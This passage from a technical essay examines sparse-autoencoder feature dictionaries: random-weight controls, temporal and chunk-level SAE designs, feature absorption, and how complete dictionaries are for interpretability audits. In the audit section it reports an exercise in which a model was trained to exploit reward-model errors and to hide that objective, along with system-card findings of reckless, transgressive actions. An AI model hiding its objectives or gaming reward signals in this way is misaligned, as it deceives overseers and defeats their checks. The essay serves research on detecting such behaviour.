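The last control is a model with the same architecture and tokenizer but random weights. The researcher trains an SAE on its activations and scores the features in the same way. This control can be hard to beat because a random model still receives real text, and its activations still depend on which tokens are present. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that SAEs explained about the same share of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations before the model was trained as after, when the share was 80 to 90 per cent in nearly every part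 of the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with automatic interpretability scores for features.

A feature for the token "ness" could easily appear in both the trained and the random model. But in the random model, the vectors for "ness" and "fulness" have no special relationship, so an SAE is unlikely to give them a shared feature. A shared feature that appears only in the trained model is much better evidence that the model has learned a unit resembling the segment. The relevant figure is therefore how much better the segments score in the trained model than in the random one.

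### How a match can be false

Features active at the last token of a word are easy to mistake for suffix features. If three common words account for 70 per cent of the occurrences of "ness", a feature active only on those three words has perfect precision, a recall of 0.7 and an F-score of 0.82. It scores higher than the feature in the invented table, even though it does not represent "ness" as a reusable part.

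A feature that appears to respond to the suffix "ness" may only respond to a few common words that end in it. To check for this, the researcher should choose the feature using half of the distinct words that end in "ness" and test it on the other half. Splitting the text at random won't expose the problem, because the same common words will appear in both halves. Made-up words such as "blickness" are a stricter test because the model can't have stored them whole. Stems such as "help" need the same check.

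A string with more than one meaning can hide a real match or create a false one. If 65 per cent of the occurrences of the segment "s" were plurals and the rest were verb endings, a perfect plural feature would have a recall of at most 0.65, and its activity on "children" would lower its precision. A false match can appear when one meaning dominates the corpus. In financial news, nearly every "bank" is a lender, so a feature for lenders would seem to match the string. Sentences about river banks, or about lenders without the word "bank", would show whether the feature follows the meaning or the string.

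*Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a notation that distinguishes three kinds of feature description. A "symbol" is an exact string such as "color", a "lexeme" also includes forms such as "colors" and "coloring", and a "field" covers related meanings such as red and blue. A researcher can write all three descriptions for a feature and test it on examples where the descriptions predict different activity. If the feature is active on "red" and "blue" as well as "color", it tracks a meaning, even if the symbol description scores well on ordinary text.

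Frequency alone can create a match in two ways. First, if a feature is active at random, its expected precision equals the segment's share of all tokens, so a segment that ends at 5 per cent of tokens has a much higher expected precision by chance than one that ends at 0.01 per cent. Second, SAE training tends to give common strings their own features, as Dooms and Wilhelm found. Comparing each segment with random substrings of the same frequency removes most of both effects. Predictability needs a separate control, as it does in tests of the model's internal units. Among equally common and equally predictable strings, the number of bits a segment saves should still predict its F-score.

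The results should include both the share of segments that have a matching feature and the share of features that have a matching segment, because the two can differ widely. A dictionary might have a feature for nearly every common suffix while most of its features track topics. Some features will match no segment, even with a perfect segmenter. One of Dooms and Wilhelm's SAEs has a feature for a number followed by "feet", "meters" or "degrees", and another for the colon in a time of day. Both follow clear rules about the text, but an MDL lexicon has no entries with a slot that any number can fill.

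## Whether training on single tokens determines what features represent

A feature may match a token because the language model uses that token as a unit, or only because of how researchers train SAEs. An ordinary SAE reconstructs each token's activation separately, so it can reduce its error by learning token features even if the model also uses longer units. SAEs often find shallow features, such as one for "The" at the start of a sentence. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) think it more plausible that the design of SAEs favours such features than that language models represent little else.

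Researchers can test this by keeping the language model fixed and changing what the SAE is trained to capture. *Tokenized SAEs* partly made this change by adding a lookup table, but its SAE still reconstructed one token at a time. Four newer designs use longer stretches of text. If token features were equally common in all of these designs, the language model would be a more likely cause than single-token training.

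### Making features agree on adjacent tokens

A Temporal SAE reserves a fifth of its features as "high-level" features. These must reconstruct the activation x as well as they can by themselves, and the full set must also reconstruct it:

loss = ‖x − x̂_high‖² + ‖x − x̂‖² + contrastive loss

The contrastive loss uses a batch of pairs of adjacent tokens, drawn from many texts. If z lists the strengths of the high-level features at one token and z′ lists them at the token before it, the loss for that pair is

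−log [exp s(z, z′) / Σⱼ exp s(z, z′ⱼ)]

Here s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the earlier tokens of all the pairs in the batch. The loss is low when a token's high-level features resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens from other texts. The full loss adds the same term with the two tokens swapped.

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features and 20 active at a time. The most useful baseline is a Matryoshka SAE, which has the same two reconstruction terms but no contrastive loss. Adding the contrastive loss barely worsened reconstruction. The Temporal SAE explained 94 per cent of the variance in Pythia, compared with 95 per cent for the Matryoshka SAE, and both explained 75 per cent in Gemma.

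On exam questions, simple classifiers identified the subject and the particular question much better from Temporal features than from the baselines' features, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. The low-level features, which had no contrastive loss, grouped tokens mainly by part of speech. Another version, for Pythia, paired each token with a random one from up to 24 positions earlier. Accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11, and accuracy for parts of speech fell by 0.10. Changing the pairing rule shifted the features from grammar towards context, even though the language model was the same.

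Bhalla and colleagues point out that the SAE learns about meaning without labels for it. But the contrastive loss directly rewards features that distinguish one text from another, and topic is an obvious way to tell texts apart.

The effect on smoothness may also not be robust. The smoothness score measures how sharply features change between adjacent tokens, so lower is smoother. In the original study, the high-level features for Pythia scored 0.09 and the low-level ones 0.17. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own Temporal SAEs on the same layer and found the opposite order, with 0.18 for the high-level features and 0.11 for the low-level ones. The two studies agree on Gemma.

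### Averaging over a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, replaced single activations with the average over one turn of a conversation. For a turn of n tokens, the SAE receives the average m and minimises the error in reconstructing it:

m = (1/n) Σₜ xₜ

loss = ‖m − m̂‖²

Averaging strongly favours topics over suffixes. Suppose a topic adds a vector of length 1 to every activation in a turn of n tokens, and a suffix adds a perpendicular vector of length 1 at a single token. At that token, a topic feature and a suffix feature each reduce an ordinary SAE's squared error by 1. In the average over the turn, the topic's vector still has length 1 but the suffix's has length 1/n, so a suffix feature reduces the error by only 1/n². The average turn in this study has about 168 tokens, so a topic feature reduces the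 error about 28,000 times as much. A feature for a short segment is therefore very unlikely to be learned unless the segment keeps recurring.

The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a million chat conversations, with 32,768 features and 128 active at a time. Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE, in which half the features must reconstruct the average and the full set must reconstruct single tokens. An error of 0 is perfect in this table, and an SAE that always returned zeros would score 1:

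| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE is worse than returning zeros. The nested SAE gives up very little accuracy on either task.

The turn-averaged features described the general character of a turn better. A language model read a summary of a turn's topic, tone, structure and other qualities, then judged which of two lists of feature descriptions covered it more completely. It chose the turn-averaged list in 87.9 per cent of comparisons. The test suits such features because the summary instructions discouraged quoting or paraphrasing the text. The judge was also unreliable. In a separate check, it chose the turn-averaged features 83.1 per cent of the time, but only 49.1 per cent when the researchers supplied the start of its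 answer.

The judge picked the right turn from ten candidates 95.0 per cent of the time with ordinary features ranked by their strongest activation, and 73.9 per cent of the time with turn-averaged features. Distinctive words identify a text, and averaging removes most of the information about them.

One of the study's hand-picked examples is the false statement that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind, while the ordinary SAE's features concerned only digits and numbers. If the feature tracks the error, it is a unit that no list of strings could contain. But it may instead track the type of puzzle, which models often get wrong. Changing the answer to 88, which is correct, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

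### Letting training choose how long a feature lasts

Luo and colleagues object that both researchers and architectures usually decide in advance which features should carry context. Their Persistent SAE learns a separate persistence λ for each feature:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The encoder gives feature j a strength aⱼ(t) at token t, but the decoder uses the running average hⱼ(t) instead of aⱼ(t). Setting λ = 0 gives an ordinary SAE, while λ = 0.9 puts only a tenth of the weight on the current token. Training minimises the usual squared error at every token, so λ rises only if earlier strengths help to reconstruct the current activation.

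Most features depend little on earlier tokens. In Pythia-160M the median λ was about 0.13, which puts 87 per cent of the weight on the current token. When the whole dictionary shared one λ, training reduced it to about 0.04. Among the published examples, the most persistent Pythia feature, for themes of ethnic diversity and discrimination, has a λ of 0.70 and loses half its strength in two tokens. A cosmology feature in Gemma-2-2B, with a λ of 0.92, takes about eight tokens to lose half its strength.

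The persistent minority still accounts for much of the reconstruction, with carried-over strengths making up about half the total in Pythia and about two-thirds in Gemma. Persistence also tended to increase with model size, from a median of 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B. This may be because larger models retain more context, or because of how the SAEs were set up. Every SAE had the same 16,384 features and could activate only about 20 new ones per token, so reusing old features may have helped more in the SAEs for larger models.

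The slowest 1 per cent of features responded to broad topics, while the faster half responded to local patterns, including the word "In" at the start of a sentence and the phrases "all of" and "U.S. Pat. No.". An MDL lexicon that allows phrases could well contain the last two. The fast features are therefore more promising for finding text segments, and they were also easier to explain in an automated test. Reconstruction was about as good as with ordinary SAEs. It captured 93 per cent of the variance in Pythia, compared with 94 per cent for ordinary SAEs, and both captured 73 per cent in Gemma.

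A low λ doesn't show that the model's own concepts are short-lived. Attention has already brought information from earlier tokens into the current activation, so the encoder can detect a topic afresh at each token and needs little memory. The slow features are smooth largely because the formula averages them across tokens. In Pythia, their running averages had a smoothness score of 0.047 (lower is smoother), but the strengths that went into those averages scored 0.206, which is rougher than the features of an ordinary SAE.

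Some evidence of persistence doesn't depend on the new design. Luo and colleagues used ordinary SAEs to measure how long the activation kept pointing in a feature's direction after the feature was active. They compared normal documents with a mixture of sentences from different documents. In their fitted curves, the effect after 64 tokens was about 26 per cent of its size after one token in normal documents, and 2 to 3 per cent in the mixture. The model may be carrying the topic forward, but the recurrence of words on the same topic in normal documents could also explain the difference. Ordinary SAEs seem to miss little information by treating tokens separately, since adding the previous token's feature strengths removed less than 1 per cent of the reconstruction error.

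Another comparison suggests that ordinary features already contain information about the topic, spread across many features. The researchers averaged the feature strengths of an ordinary SAE for Gemma over time, with a fixed λ of 0.9. A classifier using all the averaged features identified a passage's topic with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.79 without averaging and 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. However, averaging made reconstruction very poor, explaining 33 per cent of the variance or less. The Persistent SAE's advantage was that its slowest 164 features alone reached an AUROC of 0.80.

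### Training on longer pieces of text

The best-controlled comparison is in *Beyond Token Scale*, which trained every SAE on the same billion tokens, using activations from one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. It divided the text into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. For neighbouring chunks A and B with average activations m_A and m_B, the two main designs minimise

Mean-Chunk: ‖m_A − SAE(m_A)‖²

Cross-Chunk: ‖m_B − SAE(m_A)‖²

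Cross-Chunk also predicts A from B. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so attention can't carry information between them. Comparing the two designs shows which effects come from averaging and which from predicting a different passage. A third design, Joint-Chunk, combines both targets.

A language model judged 1,000 random features from each SAE by reading ten passages that strongly activated each feature. A feature passed if the judge decided that at least six of its passages shared a meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Mean-Chunk features passed 34.8 per cent of the time, against 17.2 per cent for an ordinary SAE and 16.8 per cent for a Temporal SAE. The features that failed weren't all local, because those with no recognisable pattern also failed. The judge saw no activation values, which may have made it harder to recognise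 a concept that a token-level feature detected at one point in a passage. Even so, the Mean-Chunk pass rate was about double the others on the same model and text, which is strong evidence that SAE training affects what features represent.

Cross-Chunk features were better than Temporal features at connecting passages with few words in common. Given one chunk, they ranked another from the same document among the top five of 749 candidates 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for Temporal features. The drawback is that information peculiar to one passage does not help predict the next. Even a network without a sparsity limit could predict only 68 per cent of the variance in a neighbouring chunk's average.

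The study also tested features for backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan for another, on passages rewritten without cue words such as "wait". The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66 per cent of them, and the features from the ordinary and Temporal SAEs detected fewer than 5 per cent. But the rewriting removed the words that had activated those two SAEs' features, so the gap might be smaller on ordinary text without cue words. On the original passages for five kinds of reasoning, the Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate.

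### Whose preference the features show

The designs support the hypothesis up to a point. Longer spans and different targets produce more features for topics and other general qualities, so a dictionary full of token features is poor evidence that the model has nothing else. Each new design has its own preference, however:

| SAE | Encoder input | Target | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | one activation | the same activation | whatever reduces the error at that token |
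| Temporal | one activation | the same activation | for a fifth of features, agreement between neighbours |
| Turn-averaged | average over a turn | the same average | whatever stays constant through the turn |
| Persistent | current activation, with earlier strengths carried over | current activation | gradual change, where it helps reconstruction |
| Mean-Chunk | average over a chunk | the same average | whatever stays constant through the chunk |
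| Cross-Chunk | average over a chunk | average over its neighbour | whatever the two chunks share |

An auditor therefore can't treat a feature as the model's own unit just because it stays active longer. Der and colleagues note that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs often activate at scattered positions, so smoothness isn't a reliable sign of meaning. Averaging can also create topic features from very little information, because a text's words largely reveal its topic. Training the same SAEs on a model with random weights would show how many of these features depend on anything the language model has learned.

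Reconstruction error isn't enough to choose between the dictionaries either. Temporal, Persistent and nested SAEs all reconstruct single tokens nearly as well as ordinary SAEs, although their features differ. Evidently, units of different lengths can describe the activations with about the same accuracy.

Interventions are more informative. Luo and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B to check transcripts for prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. Adding a combination of slow features to an activation changed Gemma's answer more than adding features from the baseline SAEs did. This shows that strengthening slow features can change the model's answer. Testing whether the model normally relies on them would require removing them from ordinary activations, as Cho and colleagues did with single-token features.

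The designs use adjacent tokens, conversation turns, a gradual decay or fixed-size chunks, and none uses MDL to choose its spans. Most MDL segments are far shorter than these chunks, so even a 32-token chunk may contain dozens. The experiments show what happens when an SAE has to represent a paragraph, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would learn "north" or "united states" if it were trained on segments of that size.

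### Training at segment ends

A researcher could test this by training SAEs at the ends of MDL segments. Pythia-160M would be convenient because its training text, the Pile, is public and there are already results for Temporal and Persistent SAEs at its layer 8. The researcher would compute an MDL lexicon from a sample of the Pile, allowing phrases, and mark the token in which each segment ends. If two segments end in the same token, as "ful" and "ness" do in "fulness", that token would count once.

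The first SAE would train only on activations at those marked tokens, and the second on activations at every token. If "the government of the united states" is one segment of six tokens, the second SAE receives six activations and the first receives only the one at "states", where the model could already have combined the phrase. For a third SAE, the researcher would shuffle the segment lengths within each document and cut the text again in the new order, so that the random spans have the same lengths as the MDL spans.

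With end activations alone, the random cuts are a weak control. They select tokens more or less arbitrarily, so the third SAE would be almost the same as the second with less data. The random cuts become useful if each SAE instead reconstructs the average over a span. Random spans then average over as many tokens as MDL spans but mix parts of unrelated segments. Averaging over three tokens weakens the reward for single-token detail by a factor of nine, compared with 28,000 for averaging over a typical turn, so the SAEs could still learn features for short strings.

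A fourth SAE should use spans that end only at word boundaries and match the MDL spans in length as closely as possible. Many MDL spans end where words end, and Du and Chen found that word boundaries are unusually good places to cut. If MDL spans do better than random spans but no better than word-boundary spans, the benefit comes from ending spans at word boundaries.

All the SAEs need the same number of training examples, features and active features, and several random seeds each. The researcher would then match their features to segments in the same unseen text, scoring every token. Scoring only segment ends would inflate the first SAE's score, because its training never penalised a feature for being active mid-segment. Comparisons of activation description lengths must also cover the same tokens, or the first SAE would seem to need fewer bits for a page because it skips most of the page's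 tokens.

If all the SAEs match the segments equally well, the training span doesn't explain why ordinary SAEs fail to learn segment features. If the one trained on MDL spans matches them much better, ordinary training probably keeps SAEs from finding such features, but the researcher has also imposed a preference by choosing MDL spans. The next step would be to remove the segment features from the model's activations on ordinary text and measure how much its predictions worsen, then do the same with equally strong features from the random-span SAE. If predictions worsen equally, the model relies no more on the MDL segments than on arbitrary pieces of the same length.

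## What a mismatch means for the completeness of a feature dictionary

When a dictionary has no feature for a segment such as "un-", either the SAE missed it or the model has no such unit. An auditor needs to know which, because an SAE that missed a prefix may also have missed a feature for something dangerous. How much a gap matters depends on how the auditor uses the dictionary.

### Features in real audits

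The best-documented example is a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how the researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The objective involved reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide its objective when questioned. The model also exploited the other five errors, and new ones described only in a prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

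All three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, failed. Each successful team found the objective by discovering the small set of documents about reward models. Ways to find these documents included looking for SAE features that were highly active on them and extracting information from the model by adversarial questioning. The fastest team used an SAE, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler semantic search of the training data could have led to the same answer. They also found other uses of SAEs that did better than this search.

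The SAE was useful even though nobody knew whether its dictionary was complete, since a team needed only a few informative features. Many real audits would be harder, because the training documents in this exercise stated the key facts outright. The exercise also can't show which method is best, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background.

Anthropic also reports interpretability findings in its system cards, which describe the testing of new models. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) analyzes features for "transgressive action". According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary of the card, the researchers trained an SAE on activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

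Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, combines behavioural tests, which found some reckless actions, with interpretability work, which indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. The actions alone couldn't have shown this awareness, because a model that misunderstood its instructions might have done the same things. But it would be risky to infer that a model lacks this awareness because a feature for transgressive actions stays inactive while the model deletes someone's files. The feature may not be active on every transgressive action, so the model may still represent the deletion as transgressive.

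### Three kinds of completeness

A dictionary can be complete in three ways:

- **Reconstruction:** the dictionary rebuilds the model's activations accurately.
- **Coverage:** every concept that the model uses has a feature.
- **Recall:** each feature is active on every instance of its concept.

Reconstruction is the easiest aspect of completeness to measure. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures: the share of variance explained, and the rise in next-token loss when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. In Qwen3-1.7B, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 made little difference to the variance explained but generally reduced the added loss. Two SAEs can therefore explain similar shares of variance while one preserves less of what the model needs for prediction.

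Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary covers the model's concepts. An extreme example is a dictionary with two features for each of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 small activation, one for positive values and one for negative values. It reconstructs every activation exactly, but few if any of its features stand for a concept.

Even a sparse dictionary can leave out thousands of concepts and still explain most of the variance in a model's activations. Suppose a concept occurs at one token in 100,000 and accounts for half the variance of the activations at those tokens. Omitting it leaves only 0.0005 per cent of the total variance unexplained. Bloom's layer 8 dictionary for GPT-2 small leaves 7 per cent unexplained, as much as omitting 14,000 such concepts would.

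Coverage doesn't guarantee recall either. A dictionary may have a clear feature for a concept, but feature absorption can leave it inactive on some instances because more specific features represent the concept there instead.

### The first-letter experiment

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied the first letter of a word, a concept that is easy to label. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few example words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word's token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on these activations and compared it with the SAE feature whose direction was most similar.

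The comparison covered a large public collection of SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each, and none matched the probe. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0.

At layer 3, feature 6510 of one SAE seemed to detect words starting with "s", with an F-score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". Feature 1085 was active on "short" and its variants. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "s" probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it was about five times as strong on "short" as feature 6510 was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the "s" direction.

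Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the model. Removing feature 1085 at the word "short" had a far larger effect on the model's answer about the first letter than removing any other feature. After they took the probe's direction out of feature 1085, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect. So the model represented the fact that "short" starts with "s", but the feature labelled for that concept did not activate.

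They then reproduced the problem with artificial activations made from four known concepts. An SAE with four features recovered the concepts perfectly when they occurred independently. But when B, present in 5 per cent of activations, occurred only with A, present in 25 per cent, the first feature became active only for A without B, and the second represented A and B together. The feature for A still had perfect precision, but it missed a fifth of the instances of A, so its recall was 0.8. The reconstruction was just as good, and fewer features were active. Dorrell's result about "dog" and "labrador" has the same cause.

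Absorption is a bigger problem for auditors than ordinary feature splitting. One SAE had separate features for uppercase "L" and lowercase "l", but these are easy to find and together they cover the letter. With absorption, an instance of the letter may be hidden in a feature that seems to concern only one word.

To measure how often this happens, the study counted cases where the probe was right, all the main letter features were inactive, and one other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer and pointed partly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. This is probably an underestimate because it excludes cases where several features share the absorbed concept or the main letter features are only weakly active. The method also can't measure absorption after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers,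 because attention has by then moved the information about the letter to another position.

The study found absorption in every language model SAE it tested, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. First letters may be an unusually severe test, since a feature for any word implies the word's first letter. Affixes are vulnerable for the same reason. For example, a feature for "happiness" could absorb the feature for "ness".

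### Do newer designs solve absorption?

Cao and colleagues ran absorption tests on SAEs for GPT-2 small with about 24,000 features. Their Tree SAE did better than a TopK SAE at every L0 tested and about as well as a Matryoshka SAE. With about 6,000 features, it also did better than the Matryoshka SAE. The Matching Pursuit SAE, which is also designed for hierarchical concepts, did worse than the TopK SAE.

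In a Matryoshka SAE, a small group of features must reconstruct the activation by itself, so general features in that group can't rely on more specific ones outside it. In a Tree SAE, a child feature can't absorb its parent, because the child is active only when the parent is. But if a parent wrongly stays inactive, all its children do too. The Tree SAE also has many dead features, which are never active, so it covers less than its nominal size suggests.

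### Why there is no single list

If SAEs discovered a model's true units, different SAEs should find the same ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAE features are not canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into simpler units).

Stitching tests completeness by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the feature duplicates information the smaller SAE already represented. Testing every combination would take too long, so cosine similarity was used to predict which features were new. In a GPT-2 small SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size.

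One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher where this feature was active than where it was inactive, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. An MDL lexicon that allows phrases could well contain "make sure", so comparing the smaller SAE's features with the lexicon's segments could have revealed this gap.

Some features in a larger dictionary are combinations, so it is not simply a more complete version of a smaller one. Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 features from a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-features. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein contained parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital "E", among others. Chanin and colleagues similarly found a feature for a name that included the direction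 for the name's first letter.

A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so these parts may not fully describe many features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of a fixed set of concept directions. They prove that larger SAEs then recover more of these concepts, starting with the most common, if some further conditions hold, including a suitable L0. They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the features in 4,000-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 features. SAEs trained on different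 collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features.

The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough, and in some cases it did. This seems to conflict with the finding that wider SAEs have more absorption, but the absorption study used SAEs of at most 65,000 features and activations at single tokens, where one word matters much more than in a vector for a whole text. Nobody can yet assume that a wide enough SAE would recover every general concept in an ordinary language model.

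### Would another training run find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose showed that changing the seed alone replaces most of an SAE's features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) changed the amount of training data instead. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million.

They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both methods gave it the same counterpart and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. ReLU is the standard SAE, and BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features across a batch of tokens.

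| SAE | Training activations | Same counterpart by both methods | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

An SAE trained on only 5 million activations reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, although only 2.2 per cent of the BatchTopK features were shared. More data made features more reproducible but didn't consistently reduce absorption.

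The third column is a weak test of agreement. In one example, the counterpart of a feature for the word "average" was a feature for mathematical formatting. Even the stricter figures may overstate the agreement an auditor would find after retraining from a new seed. In two of the three published example pairs, both features have the same index number in their dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights.

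The instability may matter less than these percentages suggest. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These features also lie in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear across seeds, so different SAEs may divide the same information in different ways. This is still a problem for an auditor who reads features one at a time, since one SAE may have a clear feature for a bias while another spreads the bias over several features.

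### Rare concepts

A wider dictionary can cover rarer concepts, but a short calculation shows how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose an MDL lexicon has 30,000 segments whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Suppose also that a third of the features in a dictionary of 24,576, or 8,192 features, each match one segment, starting with the most common. A third is roughly the share of lexical features that Clavié and colleagues found in search models. The share of segment occurrences with a matching feature is then about

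(ln 8,192 + 0.58) / (ln 30,000 + 0.58) ≈ 0.88

The dictionary covers 88 per cent of the segments in running text but only 27 per cent of the entries in the lexicon. Doubling its size by adding another 8,192 segment features raises coverage of the lexicon to 55 per cent, but coverage of running text only to 94 per cent.

In this example, the rarest segment with a feature in the original dictionary occurs about once in every 89,000 segments. An auditor may be looking for something much rarer. If a phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour occurs once in 10 million tokens, it appears about 30 times in the training data of an SAE trained on 300 million tokens, and giving it a feature would barely reduce the total error.

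Widening the dictionary can also make SAEs less reliable. For the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that SAEs with 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than SAEs with 16,000 at the same L0. They suggest that splitting and absorption might be responsible but didn't test this.

### What a comparison with MDL segments adds

To measure coverage and recall, an auditor needs concepts whose locations in the text are already known. People usually have to label these by hand. Chanin and colleagues avoided hand labeling by using first letters, and an MDL segmenter can avoid it by automatically locating thousands of affixes, stems, words and phrases.

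When a stable segment has no good match among the features, a linear probe can help to explain why. The auditor trains the probe to detect the segment from the model's activations and compares it with the best feature on unseen words:

| Linear probe | Best feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| detects the segment | high precision, low recall | absorption, or splitting into narrower features |
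| detects the segment | no good match | the dictionary lacks the concept or spreads it over many features |
| fails | no good match | the model may not represent the segment at this layer |

When a feature has low recall, another feature may cover the cases it misses. Suppose a feature for "un-" is active on most words with that prefix but not on "unfair". If a feature for "unfair" is active instead and partly points in the probe's direction, it has probably absorbed the prefix. Removing the part along the probe's direction and measuring how the model's predictions change would test this.

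Probes can detect strings even in a model with random weights, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the segment. Not every mismatch is a fault in the dictionary, either. For example, an auditor who ignored the lookup table in Dooms and Wilhelm's SAEs would wrongly conclude that the SAEs had missed many common strings.

The main limitation is that many things auditors look for aren't strings. In the exercise by Marks and colleagues, an MDL lexicon might have contained "reward model", and the dictionary might have had a feature for that phrase. But the hidden objective could affect a recipe that never mentioned reward models. Similarly, a feature for the word "deceive" might be active on a news report about fraud and inactive when the model itself is lying. A dictionary could match every MDL segment and still have no feature for deception or for the model's objective.

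A poor match could still be an indirect sign of problems with broader concepts. Absorption can happen whenever one concept implies another, and "lying about test results" implies "deception" much as "unfair" implies "un-". An SAE that absorbs many prefixes may therefore absorb broader concepts too, though the two rates could differ a lot.

### When a search finds nothing

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for suggesting concepts rather than for detecting named ones. A classifier for a named concept can be trained directly on the activation, which contains all the information in the SAE's output. But a researcher who wants to know why people click on certain headlines may have no concept in mind, and an SAE can supply a list of candidates.

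SAEs can be useful for finding leads even when their dictionaries are incomplete. A dictionary may still contain the one feature that leads an auditor to the right documents, and the auditor can then confirm the finding by other means. A search that finds nothing is much less reliable, because the concept may be missing from the dictionary, absorbed into another feature, or spread over several features.

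An unsuccessful search is still some evidence, but how much depends on how often such searches succeed. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden bias, and that searching the dictionary would reveal such a bias 60 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a bias falls to

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 per cent. If the search would succeed only 20 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 8.2 per cent. Reconstruction error doesn't tell the auditor which of these success rates is closer to the truth.

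### Checks an auditor can run

The auditor can start by measuring reconstruction on the kind of text the audit covers, using both variance explained and added next-token loss. The auditor can also read the passages with the highest error, since the "make sure" example shows that errors can be concentrated where a feature is missing. A more direct test is to train a probe on the leftover part of the activation, x − x̂. If the probe can detect a concept there, the SAE missed some of the information about it.

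The auditor should next measure recall on stable MDL segments and on any labelled examples of the behaviour under investigation. The auditor should also list the distinct words or situations that each feature misses, because high average recall can hide consistent gaps. Examples of a concept such as deception should cover many specific forms, since a feature that detects false promises may miss invented test results.

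Training a second SAE with a new seed and a third with more features shows how much the findings depend on one dictionary. Stitching, which moves features from the wider SAE into a narrower one, can then show which of them add information. If possible, all the SAEs should be trained on the final version of the model, because a dictionary trained on an earlier version may lack features for things the model learned later.

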